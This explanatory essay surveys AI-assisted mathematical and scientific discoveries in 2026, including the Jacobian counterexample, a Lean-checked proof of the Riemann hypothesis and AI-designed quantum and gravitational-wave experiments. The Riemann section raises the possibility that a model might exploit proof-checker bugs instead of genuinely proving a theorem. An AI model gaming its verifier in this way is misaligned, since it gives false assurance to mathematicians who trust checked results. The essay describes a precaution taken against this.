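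### Three points that go to the same place

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Subtracting y² from the first number reverses this, so the inverse is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures how a map changes volumes near a point. A value of 3 means the map triples the volume of a tiny region, a negative value means it also mirrors the region, and 0 means it flattens it. For the map above, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its modern form in 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

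Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that if the Jacobian conjecture were true, any polynomial map that is reversible near every point would be reversible as a whole. Other kinds of map don't always have this property. For example, wrapping an endless line around a circle never folds or crushes the line, yet many points of the line land on the same point of the circle.

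On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a polynomial map that does. It takes (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Readers can check by hand that it has no inverse. It sends (1, 0, 2), (0, 6, −142) and (−1, 3, 11) all to (2, 6, 0), and an inverse would have to send (2, 6, 0) back to all three. In the first two points, xy is 0, which simplifies the arithmetic. For (1, 0, 2), the first number is 2 + 0 = 2, the second is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6, and the third is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. For (0, 6, −142), the first number is −142 + 36 × 4 = 2, the second is 6, and the third is 0.

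The determinant is −2 everywhere. It comes from a table of how fast each of the three results changes with x, y and z. When x is 0, the table is short:

| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second number | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third number | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A determinant adds and subtracts products that take one entry from each row and each column. Here the only nonzero product is 1 × 1 × 2, and it is subtracted. The terms in y and z drop out, leaving −2. For other values of x, many more terms have to cancel, and algebra software can confirm that they do.

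This cancellation makes the map hard to find by blind search. Tao calculates that the determinant of a typical map of this degree has 1,329 coefficients that would all have to vanish, while the three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each to adjust. He concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

Two proof-checking programs, Lean and Isabelle, confirmed the result within about a day. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026) that the result had already been checked in Lean when he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it separately in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

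The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, because adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension and remains open in two.

### Why the map works

A day after Alpöge's post, Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), AI produced that explanation too. Tao then rewrote the idea with less specialised mathematics.

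Multiplying a linear expression in two variables, s and t, by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic can be factored this way in three ways, because it has three linear factors and any of them can be the linear expression. If the linear expression is not also a factor of the quadratic, a tiny change to the cubic changes each factor only slightly, so it's still clear which is which. Once the scale of the two expressions is fixed, the multiplication is therefore reversible nearby but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires.

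The two expressions have five coefficients in total, but the counterexample needs three variables, so Tao imposes two conditions. The first keeps the linear factor distinct from the other two and fixes the scale. The second sets the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to 1.

Alpöge's map is this multiplication in other coordinates. The linear expression is xs + (1 + xy)t. The first result is the coefficient of t³ in the cubic, the second is twice the coefficient of st², and the third is twice the coefficient of s³. So (2, 6, 0) stands for s²t + 3st² + 2t³, which equals t(s + t)(s + 2t). The three points that go to (2, 6, 0) correspond to the three ways of splitting this cubic:

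| Point | Linear expression | Quadratic expression |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | s + t | t(s + 2t) |
| (0, 6, −142) | t | (s + t)(s + 2t) |
| (−1, 3, 11) | −(s + 2t) | −t(s + t) |

It is still lucky that polynomials in three free numbers describe all the pairs of expressions that meet the two conditions. The pairs might have formed a complicated curved space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the description is so simple.

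Others soon built on the example. On 20 July A. Gallagher posted an infinite family of counterexamples, and three days later D. Speyer explained their geometry through the tangent lines of a plane curve.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, August 2026) constructs maps in every dimension above two that send any chosen number of points to the same point. Claude Fable 5 helped Gao with the proofs.

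### How Alpöge and Claude found it

Much less is public about this discovery than about the unit distance proof. According to Alpöge's post, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago asked about the problem, and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model, worked on it during the football World Cup final. Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee points out in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that neither the prompts nor the model's output is public.

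Outsiders can't tell how much Alpöge contributed. He may have only typed in the conjecture, or he may also have suggested where to look. He has the expertise to do that, since according to Roytburg he has spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. It is also unclear whether Claude found the map by reasoning, by writing a program to search for it, or both.

One amateur experiment gives a rough idea of the hints involved. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit showed the map to one copy of Claude and asked it to write hints that didn't give the answer away. A second copy, which had not seen the map, tried to find it. SonOfLilit removed details when the task was too easy and added hints when it was too hard. The hints that worked included looking in three dimensions and looking for a map that is three-to-one. This resembles Gowers's measure,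 but the hints came from a model that knew the answer, and SonOfLilit stopped before finding the shortest sufficient set.

Earlier work had also come close. In 1999 Anatoli Vitushkin published a two-to-one map with a constant determinant, but its formula involves division and is undefined along a line, so it isn't a polynomial map. Adrian Vasiu, who had written a draft on the problem with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, suggested that AI models had learned from that draft. Alpöge later said the three deserved credit to the extent that their approach plausibly led to the result. Without access to the model's reasoning, nobody outside Anthropic can determine whether it drew on the draft.

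### What mathematicians made of it

In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called it probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role so far. Mathew was less comfortable, telling Roytburg that one can check the map, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Jiang and Tao supplied much of that story within two days.

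Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, telling Mashable that a single counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture counts for much less than a proof would have, and that it mostly shows there are a lot of polynomials. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and Blumberg says Smale chose it because he expected a solution to teach people something. The follow-up work partly answers this objection by explaining the counterexample through a link with factorising cubics, though the explanation came after the counterexample.

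The result was also less of a shock to specialists than the unit distance disproof. Several had suggested before 2026 that the conjecture might be true in two dimensions but false in general. One was Arno van den Essen, who has worked on it since 1985 and was pleasantly surprised by the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), published in September, shows how to find one with elementary methods and no AI. The Jacobian result is therefore a weaker example of an AlphaZero moment in how much it surprised experts. Its strength as an example is that people had searched for so long without finding a map that fits in three lines.

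### Whether a counterexample takes less insight

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, uses the two results as examples of two kinds of AI success. It describes the Jacobian map as a needle in a haystack that is easy to recognise, and the unit distance disproof as a use of known techniques from another field. Neither result required an extensive new theory, and the essay says AI had not yet developed one.

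| | Unit distances | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | An endless series of point sets | One map |
| How to check it | Experts read a proof | Anyone can use algebra software |
| Earlier opinion | Nearly everyone believed the conjecture | Some specialists doubted it above two dimensions |
| The model's reasoning | Public in abridged form | Not public |
| Human help in finding it | None, according to OpenAI | Unknown |

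Gowers's argument that a lucky search could find a counterexample applies better to the Jacobian conjecture. A single polynomial map can disprove it, and a computer can test each candidate almost instantly, so a search can get through many wrong guesses quickly. AlphaZero's methods work best on well-defined tasks like this, with a reliable score. Tao's count of the coefficients shows that the search still needed guidance, whether from Claude or from Alpöge.

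The unit distance conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so no single drawing could disprove it. The model had to describe infinitely many arrangements of points and prove that all of them have enough pairs at unit distance. It had no quick automatic test of whether it was making progress. The result is a counterexample, but finding it required a proof, and choosing the right fields took knowledge from a distant subject. It is better evidence of general ability than the Jacobian result, even though most of the tools already existed.

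Bloom still thinks a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been more impressive, because it would probably have needed new geometric tools or revealed unsuspected structure, as Guth and Katz's work did. He calls the disproof a moderate gain in understanding, since it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected.

### Gowers's bet

Gowers didn't expect his relief to last. In May he bet that progress in AI mathematics would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. He assumed that models would keep getting cheaper to run. He wrote that the bet could fail if AI were for some basic reason much less efficient than people at exploring possible hints, but he saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning.

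The Jacobian counterexample came two months later and only partly supports him, since van den Essen's elementary route to it makes it look easier in hindsight. In the same week, Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. By late November OpenAI had released a 111-page proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4, which complements the faster method from October. Because the proof covers every possible method, it can't be explained as a lucky find among many candidates.

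## Famous problems proved in autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had been the best-known open problem in mathematics for more than a century. The proof was computer code with no readable explanation, so mathematicians knew it was right before they knew how it worked. It therefore does not fit neatly with the idea of an AlphaZero moment, in which people can see the move that surprised them.

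### Primes and the critical line

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the easiest version to understand. It uses a random model in which every number x above 1 has a 1/ln x chance of being prime, independently of the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by little more than √n, about the size of an ordinary statistical error. Up to a trillion, the model predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes, and the true number is 37,607,912,018. The difference is about 38,000, well below √n, which is a million here. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the ratio of the true number to the prediction approaches 1 as n grows, but the difference could still have been far larger than √n for bigger numbers.

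Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s above 1 it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Each point where the function equals 0 adds a wave to the count of primes, and a zero with real part β adds one that grows roughly like n^β. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on do no harm. The hypothesis, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) states it, is that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line. An online database holds more than 103 billion of these zeros, and every one is on the line.

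At the end of September, OpenAI had released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so none is more than 3/8 from the line. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. By 8 October, other researchers were improving the bound, according to *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson thinks OpenAI's result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have.

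### How a proof that nobody had read passed inspection

Alpöge's release contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. It also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Dozens of people compiled the code, and within a day the community that maintains Lean declared full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things that had to be true.

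The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had examined, so Alpöge didn't have to write his own. The code had to compile, and its final theorem had to match Mathlib's statement exactly. Two separate programs compared the two and found no difference. Lean also had to be right to accept the proof.

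This last condition had become a concern. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had never seen one do so unprompted, but as a precaution he had built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. One of these, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

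Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends on 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas but assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge first said he had left out a version in ordinary mathematical language because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted he had padded it as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone will read.

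### From 17 million lines to a few hundred pages

Shorter versions appeared almost at once. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements without proving them. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems as the original in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its length. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) then presented Sernau's arrangement in more than 550 pages, relying only on published mathematics and not on the Lean code. On 2 December *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves the central estimate unproved.

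*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a readable illustrated guide, divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that derive the hypothesis from it.

The estimate is about a weighted count of primes. For a number y, take every prime power n up to y (a prime p, or p², p³ and so on) and add up

(y/n − 1) · ln p

The expected total is y ln y − (1 + γ)y + ln 2π, where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their total is 9.11, and the expected total is 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the two totals never differ by more than about 0.046√y, which is 0.15 for y = 10.

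A zero to the right of the critical line would make this gap swing up and down in waves that grow faster than √y. To exclude such a zero, it's enough to show that the waves stay below an upper bound close to √y, however low they go. The proof establishes such a bound for carefully chosen combinations of these counts. The bound holds for every y from Y to Y^(3/2), and Y can be as large as one likes, so a growing wave would eventually exceed it. There are therefore no zeros to the right of the line, and because zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, there are none to the left either.

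The hard part is proving the ceiling, and the idea for doing so comes from Sergei Stepanov. He had found a simple way to prove an older theorem that resembles the Riemann hypothesis but concerns number systems built from polynomials. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, but if each root is repeated ten times, it has at most 100 different roots. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that had each solution as a root repeated many times. At a repeated root, the polynomial's derivatives are zero too, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to carry the method over to ordinary primes.

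Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated vanishing with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in a chain serves as one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, according to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It proposed about √X lifts to handle primes up to X, which means a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

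Controlling such a chain takes up most of the proof and draws on a great deal of existing theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### Testing the comparison with Move 37

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37 moment, when people realised that AI had overtaken them at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The proof easily meets one of the three conditions for an AlphaZero moment, that it be better than anything people had, because people had no proof.

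The proof also can't be a copy of an earlier one. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo on the same day, but it uses a different argument, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

It is less clear how much of the strategy was Claude's. Alpöge writes that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Torres, citing Quanta, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone than the unit distance disproof is, even though the problem was much more famous.

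The condition about expert opinion is the hardest to meet. Nearly all mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, so its truth surprised hardly anyone, whereas the unit distance disproof and the 9/4 exponent contradicted what most experts believed. The surprise was how early the proof came. A week before it, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. These forecasts are opinions about how fast AI is improving. Go players had a reason to think a fifth-line shoulder hit was a bad move, but nobody has shown that number theorists had rejected long chains of theta lifts in the same way, and they may never have considered them.

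The √X chain is the best candidate for a Move 37 within the proof. For now, the evidence that it would have looked absurd comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic and wrote after it had succeeded. Specialists in theta lifts could provide much better evidence by saying what they would have advised a student who proposed it.

Everyone soon knew that the November 2026 proof was correct, but hardly anyone could identify its key idea, whereas in the Go match in Seoul the move was plain to see and nobody knew whether it was good.

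### Whether an unread proof is a discovery

Brian Conrad, a mathematician who had supervised Masullo, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) asks in reply whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. Persiflage argues that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true.

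On this account, Alpöge literally "discovered" the proof. Persiflage borrows Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge found the book with the proof in it, and now everyone can try to read it. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the image makes Alpöge sound too passive. It also makes the search sound too easy, because choosing the right book in such a library is the whole achievement.

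Another reader points to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accept although nobody understands the whole proof. The comparison is only partly fair, because that proof is spread over many papers, and the people who wrote each one understood it. When Alpöge released the Lean files, nobody understood large parts of them.

Such a proof counts as a new strategy if its method can be reused. Professional Go players copied AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences without fully knowing why they worked, and that was enough to make the sequences part of Go. The Lean files established on the first day that the theorems were true. Sernau's and Liu's versions show that the method can be taken apart and reassembled, but they prove the same theorems. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis as well, which covers still more functions. The case for calling it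 a new strategy will be much stronger if other people or AI systems can use long chains of theta lifts on a problem that Alpöge didn't have in mind.

### Other proofs, and what was new in them

An expert identified the new part of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture within days. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by guessing one value and following the links to the others. Khot conjectured that when a few rules have to be broken, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

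Many results in computer science depended on this conjecture. One concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Now that the conjecture has been proved, we know that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released the proof in early October. Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In this field, a construction is a method for translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one, so it is usually the central part of the proof. Because Moshkovitz knew what people had tried, this assessment is better evidence of a new idea than anything yet published about the theta lifts.

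The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern a calculation called the permanent, which differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A 20×20 determinant takes a few thousand steps, while writing out a 20×20 permanent directly takes more than two billion billion products. Shortcuts exist, but since the late 1970s theorists had suspected that no formula or procedure built from additions and multiplications could make the permanent easy to compute for large tables. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that none can. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". His remark is about the theorem's importance and is little evidence of whether the method was new.

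An OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. The conjecture dates from 1991 and limits how sharply waves can focus when averaged over a period of time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, in any number of dimensions. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

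OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down when the flow starts out smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the solution took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. It is weaker evidence that AI can find its own ideas, because people dispute how much it relied on earlier human work.

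By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in early October each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so it solved fewer than one in ten. This rate partly addresses Melanie Matchett Wood's complaint that the unit distance result came without a failure rate. It also raises the suspicion that AI solves whichever famous problems suit it, and that people then admire those solutions.

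Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis removes the suspicion that winners were picked afterwards. He says that for three decades people named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good answer, and the result also favours Gowers's bet that progress would continue. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on "anything you can definitely test".

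### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

One result from that autumn, about lattices, immediately mattered outside mathematics. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest steps between its points is very hard when the grid is described awkwardly, and new encryption systems rely on this difficulty to resist quantum computers. Many of them use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes keys shorter.

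On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. As a rough illustration, for a problem of size n = 1,024, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2^1024 steps, while a quasi-polynomial method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2^100. 2^100 is still a huge number, but the gap grows quickly with n.

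The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use structured lattices. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems. Three other papers that Anthropic published the same day support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

This algorithm is closer to Move 37 than the Riemann proof is, in that it is a method someone with a large enough quantum computer could run. Computer-checked proofs support it. We also know that cryptographers expected problems of this kind to be hard, because governments don't build standards on problems that cryptographers expect to be easy. But the algorithm doesn't break the standards themselves, so it has weakened experts' confidence in structured lattices without proving that confidence wrong.

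### Solving problems and understanding them

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because people could rarely solve a hard problem without developing ideas that others could use.

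In October, Terence Tao, one of the signatories, warned in posts quoted by Quanta Magazine that companies were harvesting solutions on a scale that leaves whole fields "much less fertile". A solution normally leads to talks, simpler proofs and new questions, and a bulk release can cut this short. An anonymous joke in the same article compares OpenAI's release to the final ten minutes of 500 films that nobody has seen.

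Other mathematicians were calmer. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin said there was no hurry and that people would eventually study the results. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University thought it was better for OpenAI to publish than to keep secrets. Persiflage, who tells students that understanding is the goal, wrote "Now the work on RH can begin" after Alpöge's release.

That work began at once, with guides and shorter proofs. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. An AI solution can evidently still prompt the follow-up work that Tao fears losing. But the Riemann hypothesis is an exceptionally favourable case, and few of OpenAI's 377 results will attract that much interest. AI also did part of the explaining, since Rubinstein wrote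 his guide with the help of three AI systems.

The medallists' main claim has become easier to defend since September. On 21 November, mathematicians had a certain solution to their most famous problem and almost no understanding of it, so the two really can come apart. Even the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

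In August, before any of these results, the philosopher Toby Ord made a different argument in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, which describes mathematics as a series of layers. Machines took over calculation in the twentieth century, then the rearranging of formulas, and are now taking over proof. Ord places asking the right questions and founding new fields above proof. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved one every microsecond, in no particular order, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Someone has to go more or less straight to the questions worth asking, and Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI could do this. This skill is also hard to train because there is no good way to score it.

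Ord tries to measure how much of the work of solving a problem lies in posing the question. A yes-or-no question contains all but at most one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. By this count, Riemann did nearly all the work in 1859, when he stated his hypothesis and gave up on proving it after what he called "some fleeting vain attempts". The 167 years that followed suggest that the count does not measure difficulty. Ord allows that when the question is to find a proof, the information in the proof also counts, but a short proof that needs a new idea can be harder to find than a long routine one. Gowers's measure, the number of hints an expert would need, reflects difficulty better.

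The autumn's results are consistent with Ord's view, because people had posed all of these problems. But asking questions and proving answers are harder to separate than Ord's layers suggest. To find a long proof, a system has to decide which intermediate statements are worth trying, because there are far too many to try them all. Claude made a choice of this kind when it proposed √X theta lifts. In a footnote, Ord also counts inventing powerful methods and new mathematical objects as deeper work, and if Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, AI has already done some of that.

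Whether AI can found a new field is still untested. Ord's own examples show how slowly people do it. He says someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. AI has been proving important theorems for less than a year, so its failure to found a field in that time is very weak evidence that it can't.

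## Laboratory science: designs that experiments must test

A chess program gets a reliable result at the end of every game, and Lean can check even a very long proof within hours. A physicist testing a new design for an experiment has to buy the parts, align them and take measurements, and a biologist testing a new protein has to make it. Programs in these fields therefore do most of their searching in simulation, where trials are quick and inexpensive, and people test only a few candidates in the laboratory. A design that looks brilliant in simulation may depend on an error or omission in the simulation.

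### A quantum experiment that broke its designer's limit

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger, wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons. He and his colleagues presented it in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015). Entangled particles share one quantum state, so measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary shared cause could explain.

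Krenn described the search to Dharna and colleagues. The program had a description of what each optical part in the laboratory does to light. It combined parts at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and reported any arrangement that left all the photons maximally entangled. It also added useful arrangements to its toolbox, so later designs could use them as single parts.

One task was to create entanglement with as many dimensions as possible. If two photons are always both red or both green, their entanglement has two dimensions, and a third shared colour makes three. Krenn let the program use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He assumed that the limit was 3 × 3 = 9, but a week later the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

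In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second did, and the photons' paths overlapped so that nothing revealed which crystal had produced them. The choice of crystal became one more property to entangle. After days of discussion with Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique he had never heard of, which Leonard Mandel's group had published in 1991.

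The limit of nine was one student's assumption, which is much weaker evidence of expert opinion than the commentary on Move 37. Mandel's technique wasn't new either, but the program had no papers to copy from, and Krenn says nobody had connected the technique with entanglement before. He and his co-authors generalised the idea by hand and published it in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity", though he says none of them invented it.

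### From a strange design to a rule people can use

Krenn's group also counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The group could then draw an experiment as a graph, with a point for each photon path and a line for each source that sends photons down two paths.

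A later program, PyTheus, searches these graphs. It starts with a very general one, calculates how far its output is from the desired state, and adjusts the numbers attached to the lines to reduce the difference. This works better than random assembly because the effect of each small change shows which way to adjust the numbers.

Krenn's student Soren Arlt used PyTheus to look for the best way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. The standard method, from 1993, starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each. PyTheus's design had neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

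The design uses four sources and four paths:

| Source | Sends a pair down paths | Polarisation on path 1 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 1 and 3 | Vertical |
| P₂ | 2 and 4 | Vertical |
| P₃ | 1 and 2 | Horizontal |
| P₄ | 3 and 4 | Horizontal |

Each source emits a photon pair only occasionally, and the experimenters keep the cases in which one photon arrives on every path. Two pairs can produce this result only if they come from P₁ and P₂ or from P₃ and P₄. A pair from P₁ and one from P₃, for instance, would put two photons on path 1 and none on path 4. The photons on paths 1 and 4 are both vertical if the pairs come from P₁ and P₂, and both horizontal if they come from P₃ and P₄. Nothing in the apparatus records which case occurred, so both possibilities remain and these two photons are entangled, although they came from different sources.

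Krenn's team confirmed the design mathematically, and then a group in Nanjing built it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, report a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended state. In a standard test of entanglement, where ordinary correlations can't exceed 2, they measured 2.27, more than three standard errors above the limit. They also entangled the photons without detecting anything on path 3, which is impossible with entanglement swapping, but the fidelity fell to 0.614.

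This is the best example of an AlphaZero moment in laboratory science so far. The program worked out the design from the rules of optics, an expert thought it was wrong, and the apparatus worked. There is less evidence that the design is better than the old method. It needs less preparation and fewer detected photons, but the Nanjing group says only that it might reduce the resources needed for quantum networks. Physicists have at least adopted its principle, path identity, which the review *Colloquium* (2026) describes alongside other ways of entangling identical particles.

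### Gravitational-wave detectors that nobody has built

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light from two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes an arm's length by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better detector layouts using the program Urania.

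Urania sets a detector's layout by adjusting numbers. It works on a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, and setting a mirror to let all light through has the same effect as removing it. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and different settings produce different detectors. Urania improved about 1,000 designs at a time, picked good ones more often for further work, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

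It produced about 50 designs that in simulation beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors. The researchers first tuned Voyager's own settings for each type of signal, so a design could beat it only by having a better layout. The largest gains in sensitivity ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the signal. For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the average gain was 4.1 times. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

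One of these designs sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before detection. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that if students had brought him the design, he would have said, "No, no, that's ridiculous." After months of work, his team concluded that the ring probably used a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that such insights would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive from the start. The gains over Voyager are far larger, but they apply to particular frequencies and to future equipment.

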